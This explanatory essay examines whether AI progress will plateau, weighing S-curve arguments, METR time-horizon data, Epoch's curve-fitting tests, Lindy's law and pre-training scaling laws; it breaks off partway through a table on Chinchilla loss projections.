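# Whether AI progress will plateau: S-curves, pre-training gains and reinforcement learning where answers are hard to check

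## What would it mean for AI progress to plateau?

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks. Their abilities have grown quickly since the early 2020s, and researchers disagree about whether that growth will last. Those who expect a plateau argue that technologies tend to follow S-curves, improving slowly, then fast, then levelling off near a ceiling. They also argue that developers have already made the large gains available from pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training. Many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, which they say works mainly where a machine can check the answer. Their opponents reply that similar forecasts have failed before and that new sources of improvement have replaced the old ones.

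In this debate, a plateau is a lasting fall in the rate at which the best systems improve on a stated measure. A few months without a notable release would not count as one, and systems could keep improving during a plateau, only more slowly.

### How developers make a current model

Every stage of making a model uses compute. Engineers measure compute, the amount of calculation, in operations or in hours of running a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI calculation.

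In pre-training, developers gather a large corpus of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that does come next slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model has picked up grammar, facts and some skill at whatever the corpus contains, but it is weaker where the corpus has gaps. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, points out that pre-training data often lack good examples of reasoning and planning, which limits what models can do in mathematics or as agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own).

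Post-training addresses those gaps. Developers use people's ratings of sample answers to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Sometimes a program can do the grading, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a result with a known solution. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward.

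Compute also matters after training. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was the company's first "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Longer chains use more inference compute, the compute used to run a trained model, and tend to produce better answers. CFG explains that they also help training, because a model that reasons for longer reaches the correct answer more often and so gives RL more correct answers to reinforce.

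A developer can therefore use compute in several places. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was speaking of one of them when he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. When the o1 models were new, CFG compared the situation to a car industry in which combustion engines were improving more slowly just as electric cars reached the market.

### Four claims under one word

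People who say AI is hitting a wall may mean different things, and they often cite evidence for one claim as if it supported another.

The mildest claim is that returns diminish, meaning that each extra unit of compute brings less improvement than the one before. This can hold for years while the best systems keep improving just as fast, because developers use more and more compute. Suppose a model's score on some open-ended measure rises by 10 points each time its compute grows tenfold, and a developer goes from 1 unit to 10, then to 100, then to 1,000, one step a year. The score rises by 10 points every year, but the average gain per added unit falls from about 1.1 points in the first year, when 9 units are added, to 0.11 in the second, when 90 are added, and 0.011 in the third, when 900 are added.

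A plateau in the strict sense, where the score itself rises more slowly, also requires growth in compute to slow. If the same developer can only double compute each year, the yearly gain drops to 3 points, even though the relation between compute and score has not changed. If compute triples, the gain is 4.8 points. The world's stock of AI hardware is growing at roughly that pace. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, cites Stanford University's AI Index for growth of more than threefold a year since 2022. Much of the dispute is about how long anyone can pay for that growth. Better algorithms can make up for slower spending because they raise what each unit of compute achieves.

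A full stop, in which the best systems no longer improve, is a much stronger forecast than a slowdown. Press coverage tends to blur the two. For example, Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, asks whether progress "stalls out or slows to a crawl". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the article, sees a "clear possibility" of a wall, meaning an unforeseen difficulty that nobody solves quickly. But he calls stalled progress "a minority scenario" and expects advances to continue.

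Finally, progress may continue in some fields and stall in others. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published results that included more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

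However, AI can be weak at one kind of work and still be improving at it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's own coding agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running trained models. Showing that progress on either kind of task had stopped would require figures from several dates. OpenAI does give such figures for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents' estimated success rate on these rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

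### Why the measure matters

Some measures must flatten however much the systems improve. On a test scored from 0 to 100%, a system near the top can gain only a few more points. Banyan Hill, citing the AI Index, reports that systems went from solving about 60% of a set of software engineering problems to nearly 100% in a single year. A chart of that test will be almost flat from now on, so it can't be used to judge whether the systems are still improving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* acknowledges that evaluations are not keeping up with AI progress. Test designers respond with harder tests, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from Second Thoughts, points out that this leaves a series of separate curves, with no common scale for plotting a long-term trend.

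An open-ended measure has no maximum score. The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. But METR has to estimate it from a finite set of tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. When METR (2026) revised its task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though the models themselves had not changed.

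The axis matters as much as the test. Imagine a model line whose odds of answering a test question correctly triple every year:

| Year | Odds, right to wrong | Score | Gain in points | Triplings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 | 4 |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 96% | 6 | 5 |

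The score traces an S-curve, with its inflection point (where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow) at 50%. A chart of the odds bends upwards ever more steeply, while a chart of the triplings is a straight line. Someone who looked only at the score from year 3 onwards would report a plateau, and someone who looked at the odds would report an explosion, even though both measures come from the same answers. Readers of AI charts often meet this problem because many of the charts have a logarithmic axis, on which equal steps upwards stand for equal multiplications. A straight line on such an axis means exponential growth, as Lee points out.

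Probably no axis shows the growth of capability itself, because general capability has no natural unit. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature at 10 degrees as at 80, but a test mark does not always represent the same difference in ability. A pupil who moves from 40 marks to 60 has improved, but whether that improvement is as large as a move from 60 to 80 depends on which questions the examiner set. Marks can rank pupils, or models, but they do not measure how far apart they are.

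The research group Epoch AI tries to get round this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The index assumes that a model's score on a test follows the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a expresses how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch then looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. If C rises by equal steps, the formula produces exactly the pattern in the table above. But the equal steps come from the formula. Another curve of roughly the same shape could fit the scores as well and would put somewhat different distances between the models. The broad trend would probably survive such a change. A harder problem is that designers choose new tests to tell the current models apart, so a change in the tests can pass for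 a change in the pace of progress.

Hours of human work are not units of capability either, though they seem more concrete. Lee gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours, twice the estimate for the model that had led two months earlier. If capability were proportional to hours, those two months would have added as much as the whole earlier history of computing, which hardly anyone would accept. Measured in doublings, the same advance is one step among many.

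Rescaling a measure of AI progress does not change how it ranks systems. If the best systems stopped improving altogether, every sound measure would therefore show a flat line. A slowdown can appear on one measure and not on another, because identifying it requires comparing the sizes of improvements, which depend on the scale. Economic measures avoid some of this problem, since people care about income and employment for their own sake, but they give yet another picture. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes the findings of an expert panel that assesses the field every five years. The panel credits the past five years with major advances but finds that AI's economic effect does not yet appear in macroeconomic data.

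### The plateau argument as a chain

The argument for a plateau is that apparently exponential growth is often the early part of an S-curve, which later flattens. Banyan Hill describes critics who believe that researchers have already made the easiest gains and that further progress will be slower and more expensive. The newsletter quotes the AI Index's opposite conclusion, that "AI capability is not plateauing". METR's study of Anthropic also suggests that progress is continuing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the scores of the company's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That ratio comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, so it assumes that the steps of the index are equal. Outsiders also cannot check it properly, because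 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Another claim is that pre-training has already delivered most of its gains. The Stanford panel holds a version of this view. In Constantin's account, scaling is running short of new, high-quality data, and compute for the leading models costs too much. METR saw no significant bottleneck in data or compute at Anthropic for the next 12 months, though The Indian Express also quotes METR's warning that it is not confident in that assessment. CFG accepts that pre-training may be yielding less but denies that AI progress as a whole must slow down as a result.

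The last claim is that RL, which took over as a source of gains, works only where answers are easy to check. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in training them beforehand to use web browsers and spreadsheets, and if they will not, human-level AI is not close. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that machine-scored tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. He calculates that the time horizons these tests imply at 80% success are 33 times those in OpenAI's data on its own research. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's chart covers only software tasks and that a 50% success rate is a low bar. CFG, however, suggests that models which reason for longer can help to verify other models' output, and that this could extend RL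 to more kinds of work. METR's November update lends some support to both sides. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

These claims depend on one another. An S-curve implies that growth will flatten, but not when. The end of pre-training gains would indicate when if nothing had replaced them, but RL and longer reasoning did. The case for a plateau therefore rests mostly on the claim about checkable answers. That claim most directly implies uneven progress, with mathematics and code moving ahead of everything else. It implies a general slowdown only if skills learned in code don't transfer to other areas and better coding doesn't speed up AI research itself. The second condition already looks doubtful at Anthropic, where METR, according to The Indian Express, attributes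 most of the recent acceleration to AI, chiefly through researchers who use the models as assistants.

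## Can the curve of past progress show that a plateau is near?

If AI progress follows an S-curve, existing measurements might already show signs of the bend. Several researchers have looked for one, mostly in METR's time horizons, and have drawn opposite conclusions from nearly the same data. Much of the disagreement comes from the mathematics of the curve.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

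The standard S-curve is the logistic function,

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

where y is the growing quantity, t is time, K is the ceiling and r sets the steepness. The inflection point comes at time t0, when y has reached half of K. Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters. Dropping the 1 leaves

E = K e^(r(t − t0))

which is an ordinary exponential that never flattens. Dividing the first formula by the second gives

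y / E = 1 − y/K

So the logistic curve lies below its matching exponential by exactly y/K, the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. It is 5% below the exponential at 5% of the ceiling, and 20% below at 20%. The table shows a quantity that initially doubles every 4 months. The third column gives how long a doubling would take at the growth rate at that point.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Current doubling time | Months since the 5% mark |
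|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 months | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 5 months | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months | 17 |
| 80% | 80% | 20 months | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 40 months | 30 |

Measurements of AI are far too noisy to reveal a gap of 5% or 20%. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, while the gap is only a factor of two even at the inflection point. Using data from many models helps, but the forecaster has to estimate r and t0 from the same points, and a slightly lower r can hide most of an early gap. The ceiling is even harder to estimate. When the matching exponential has reached 5.26, a curve with a ceiling of 100 has reached 5.00 and one with a ceiling of 1,000 has reached 5.24, so a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the data by only about 5%.

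METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation keeps its estimates, explains that small differences in the early data can produce wildly different ceilings. (Researchers who fit S-curves to a single RL training run have an easier job, because they can take many measurements along the way.)

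The same arithmetic also weakens the case for extrapolating the exponential. In the table, the S-curve goes from being indistinguishable from an exponential to reaching half its ceiling in 17 months, so steady growth today is weak evidence that the ceiling is far away.

The relative growth rate of a logistic curve is r(1 − y/K), which falls from the start, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If doubling times are getting shorter, the series can't be a single logistic curve, whatever the ceiling. On a logarithmic axis, the logistic curve bends downwards throughout, with no inflection point. A claim that AI has passed its inflection point therefore holds only for a particular unit, such as hours.

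### New technologies on top of old ones

A long rise can also consist of several S-curves, each starting as the previous one flattens. In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply to the S-curve argument, Scott Alexander uses the airspeed record as an example. As he understands it, the record represents three or four generations of technology, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Engineers refined each kind of engine until it neared its physical limits, then replaced it with a better one, so the record kept climbing. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h, with what Alexander describes as ramjets, because nobody had enough economic or regulatory support to develop a successor.

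A forecaster who had correctly worked out the limits of the propeller would still have been wrong about the aircraft speed record, because a new kind of engine raised it further. A few decades later, it would have been just as wrong to assume that another new engine would always arrive. AI progress might also be a series of S-curves, with pre-training as the first and, since late 2024, reasoning trained with RL as the second. A curve fitted to past progress can't show whether a third will follow.

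### METR's time horizons

Most of the dispute is about one series of measurements. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR gives it a suite of tasks, about 230 of them in roughly 80 families according to METR (2026), and has it attempt each task several times. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR also pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits the formula

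p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β expresses how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes a single model's results on short and long tasks. It has no bearing on whether progress over the years will flatten.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The table below gives Lee's rounded estimates for some of the leading models since then. The last column is calculated from those estimates.

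| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The pace is uneven, but it has quickened since o1. Others saw the same thing as the series grew. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the results after METR revised its task suite in January 2026, described growth of about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024. Its author expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

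Small differences in the doubling time can change a forecast by years. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projects that AI systems would manage a month of human software work (167 hours) by the end of 2027 if the doubling time is four months, and by the end of 2029 if it is seven. The author favours the faster rate but would not extend either trend much beyond one month of work.

Errors in the human times could distort these trends. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its sample of people is very small and biased. A bias that makes every human time too long by the same percentage would change the horizons but not the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than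 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

A tenfold increase in task length may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the advance from GPT-4 to o1 falls in that range. If Fithian is right, the table overstates how much models improved in those 21 months, and the acceleration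 afterwards was larger than it looks.

The original chart is of little use for judging progress after the spring of 2026. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The web page also listed several recent models without an estimate, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The chart would not have shown a slowdown or a further acceleration that began that summer.

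METR's November 2026 update still found exponential growth in some capabilities and added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America also mentions a test in which models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but a single result doesn't show how fast models are improving.

### Epoch's test for a change of pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compares growth curves more formally, using four measures. These are the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure Epoch built from several mathematics tests, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models have five attempts to write machine-learning code without external tools. On the Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, a gain of about 18 points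 a year.

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, where y is the score and t is the time in years:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Can jump, change slope, or both |
| Broken line | One line, or two joined at a break | Can speed up or slow down |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up gradually |
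| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Speeds up by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t0 − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can almost always be made to fit old data, so Epoch tested the curves on data they had not yet been fitted to. For METR's horizons, for example, Epoch first fitted the curves to results up to January 2024 and compared their predictions with later results. It then added one more observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the series. The main score was the typical prediction error over the following six months. Epoch also checked whether the best-scoring curve changed when it selected the models differently or left some of them out.

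Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three measures. The curve that fit best overall treated reasoning models separately: they started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch does not give a precise growth rate. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon for METR's series, so acceleration there means growth faster than exponential.

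WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration: a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch suggests that recent RL training has not concentrated on work under limits as tight as this test's. But the test has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which makes any break in the trend hard to detect. Epoch adds that the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both fields, and programs can check the answers, so progress on other work may not have sped up.

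Epoch's study looked for acceleration, and none of its eight curves has a ceiling. Epoch constrained the quadratic and the log-augmented line so that they could not bend downwards. The broken line and the reasoning split could have shown a slowdown and didn't, but we can't use the study to estimate how far away a ceiling might be.

METR's study of Anthropic extends the evidence to October 2026 and found that progress there had become nearly twice as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, and two of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast.

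The choice of curve matters here too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no other change in pace. The unreleased models that METR saw at Anthropic count against that reading. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different lines and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the points quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a steeper slope would keep adding to the gains after the jump. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right because of Anthropic's redactions, but none of them includes a slowdown.

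### A curve with its inflection in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) is the best-known attempt to find a bend in METR's data. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Its mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth remains plausible.

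The difference in error is weak evidence. Both figures measure how well a curve matches the data it was fitted to, and the logistic curve has three adjustable numbers where the exponential has two. More seriously, the two curves were fitted by minimising different errors. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, so being 10% off on a 150-minute horizon adds 225 to the total squared error, while being off by a factor of two on a 4-minute horizon adds at most 16. Their fit therefore depends mostly on the most recent models and hardly at all on the first five years of the series.

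A rough reconstruction shows that the logistic curve fits about a year of data well but gets the earlier years badly wrong. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimate for GPT-5, from two months after the supposed inflection in June, was 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve should have been below that in June, so its ceiling can't be much more than four and a half hours. With that ceiling, a curve that also passes through o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 has to be extremely steep. Extended back to March 2023, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than half a minute, whereas METR measured about 4 minutes. The error is roughly tenfold, but it amounts to only a few minutes, so it barely affects a score calculated in raw minutes.

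The paper's own figures suggest the same caution. Ge and colleagues also tried a model in which two parts of AI capability both grow exponentially. Its squared error was 2,874.67, more than eight times that of METR's simple exponential. But METR's curve is a special case of this more flexible model, which would have fit at least as well if fitted to the same target. The researchers instead fitted it to AI models' passes and failures on individual tasks. So the errors can't be used to rank the explanations, and the researchers list the unfair comparison among the paper's limitations.

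Their second argument depends less on the fit. They treat a model's capability as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

"Base" is what the model can do without trained reasoning, and "reasoning" is zero for models that lack it. The two γ values are constants to be estimated. If both parts follow S-curves, the estimated inflection point is 21 November 2024 for the base part, shortly after the first reasoning model, and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning part. On this account, gains from pre-training slowed, reasoning became the main source of progress, and gains from reasoning will soon slow too.

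Ge and colleagues support the idea with a theorem. Let σ(x) stand for 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and multiply k such curves whose inflection points are α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

with α at least 2. The proof uses the fact that each factor is close to an exponential before its inflection point and close to 1 after it. At first all k factors are growing and f rises like e^(kx). Each time a factor levels off, one power of e^x drops out. After the last inflection point f stays between 1/4 and 1, which is the plateau.

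With three technologies, growth goes from e^(3x) to e^(2x) to e^x and then stops. On a logarithmic axis this product gets flatter from start to finish, but METR's series got steeper after 2024, so the theorem doesn't reproduce the history it is supposed to explain. The fitted formula can reproduce it because of the 1 inside the brackets. While reasoning is weak, the bracket stays near 1, and it can then rise quickly. The final plateau follows because the number of technologies is fixed in advance. The researchers say their model assumes that progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough.

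### How the projections have fared

New models soon cast doubt on the simple logistic curve. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That figure isn't directly comparable with the paper's data, because METR had changed its task suite. Ge and colleagues used results from 170 tasks. On the newer suite of about 230 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours. If the change inflated the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by the same proportion, its horizon on the old suite would be about 9 hours, with an interval from just under 4 hours to 50 hours. The central estimate is twice the highest ceiling that the curve allows, but the bottom of the interval is below that ceiling, so this one model makes the curve unlikely without ruling it out. Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon is at the limit of what METR can measure, makes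 it less likely still.

The model with two technologies is harder to test because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then falls behind. No result from the spring can therefore count against it. The later evidence uses other measures, but in both its November update and its study of Anthropic, METR found rapid growth on checkable tasks, which is the opposite of what the model projects.

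There is also some evidence about base capability, whose growth should have been slowing since late 2024. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests of an OpenAI model from September 2026 that had to answer without writing out a chain of thought. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had earlier forecast that no-CoT time horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their estimate for GPT-6 Astra is already 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved almost the whole test suite, and RL may also have improved what the model can do without written reasoning. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with base capability levelling off two years earlier.

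Not every measure supports the exponential trend. Naam extended METR's trend to September 2026 using the Epoch index and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work, so OpenAI's estimate must be about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. This covers only a few months at one company, but it is a reason not to assume that the METR curve describes work outside the test suite.

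### Lindy's law and the 22% estimate

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, but objects to the assumption that it will do so just when somebody happens to analyse it. He gives three examples of this mistake. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but in many countries they kept falling. Forecasters predicted each year that solar installation would level off, but it kept growing at the same rate. The third example, which he considers the worst, is the paper by Ge and colleagues, because the next model released landed far from their curve.

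The examples show that people often forecast a plateau too early. They can't show what share of these forecasts fail, because Alexander picked failures and didn't count the forecasts that came true. He also describes the paper as a prediction of the likely path, which is less cautious than the paper itself.

He then asks what to expect when a process is completely mysterious, and answers with Lindy's law: a process will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The reasoning is that an observer has no grounds for thinking that they have arrived at a special moment. Suppose a trend has lasted a years and will last T years in total. If the moment of observation is random, the fraction a/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least another s years if T is greater than a + s, which is the same as saying that a/T is smaller than a/(a + s). Because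 the fraction is uniform, the probability of that is a/(a + s), and the probability that the trend ends within s years is

P = s / (a + s)

Alexander dates the modern trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, and the chance that it ends within seven years is 50%. The "average" in his statement of the law must mean the median, because the formula makes very long survival likely enough that the mean is infinite.

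The result depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend. If the trend began with GPT-1, which Alexander places in 2017, it was nine years old when he wrote, and the chance of its ending within two years falls to 18%. If it began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, it was about 20 months old, and the chance rises to about 55%. The later date fits Alexander's wording better, because he says the time to the next change in a trend should be about the same as the time since the last one, and Epoch's study dates the last change to the arrival of reasoning models. But the rule covers any change of shape, including a further acceleration, so the chance of a slowdown must be smaller than the chance of a change.

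Lindy's law also assumes that the observer knows nothing else, which Alexander doesn't think is true of AI. Forecasters know roughly how fast companies can build data centres and at what cost, though not how long researchers will keep finding ways round shortages of data. He recommends the law only to people who distrust detailed models of AI progress, and he asks anyone who predicts a plateau from a detailed model to say what the model is. Ge and colleagues reach a similar position from the opposite direction. They think the future of the curve depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, and that forecasters can judge this only from knowledge of the field.

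## Have the gains from pre-training run out?

The claim that pre-training has stalled can mean three different things, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord separated in an exchange with other forecasters. The first is that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute, have stopped working. The second is that developers are increasing pre-training compute more slowly than before. The third is that a tenfold increase in compute adds less useful ability than it used to. Ord thinks the scaling laws may well still hold, and he bases his case for a slump on slower growth in compute and smaller practical returns.

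### The scaling laws

Developers judge pre-training by the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each position in the text, the evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss is the average of these numbers. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%.

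Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell very regularly as compute grew. Their formula is

L = (C0 / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C0 is a constant. It assumes that the developer divides the compute in the best way between a larger model and more text. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. So returns per unit of compute were already diminishing steeply in 2020, years before anyone spoke of a wall. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curve over the range they tested, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

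They also advised developers to use most additional compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers roughly followed this advice and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens each.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion after training more than 400 models. They described the loss with the formula

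L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. The A term is the extra loss from a model of limited size, and the B term is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to use about 1% less text. The best split is the one where the gain from the first change exactly cancels the harm from the second, which happens when

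αA/N^α = βB/D^β

As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, α and β are almost equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant, at about 20, whatever the compute budget. With ten times the compute, the numbers of parameters and training tokens should each grow by about 3.2 times.

Hoffmann's team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model, had used the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tests. Kaplan's advice had gone wrong partly because of how his team set the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Training programs lower this rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, so losses measured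 partway through were higher than they would have been in shorter runs planned to end at that point. Hoffmann's team believes this helped tilt the results towards large models.

Their own formula also needed a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of a dot, and fitted the formula again:

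| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | About 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | About 20 |

The original fit contradicted Chinchilla itself, which was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their program had stopped searching too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. It also produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more exact reading of the published charts and got an interval more than forty times as wide as the original. Neither check changed the advice to increase model size and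 the amount of training text together.

The correction matters to the plateau question because it raises the floor, E. Chinchilla's loss is only 0.16 above the floor with the corrected constants, down from 0.23 with the original ones. The next table shows what the corrected formula predicts when a developer starts from Chinchilla and increases model size and the amount of training text by equal factors.

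| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Loss | Distance above the floor | Fall in loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 0.157 | – |
| 10 | 1.921 | 0.104 | 2.7% |
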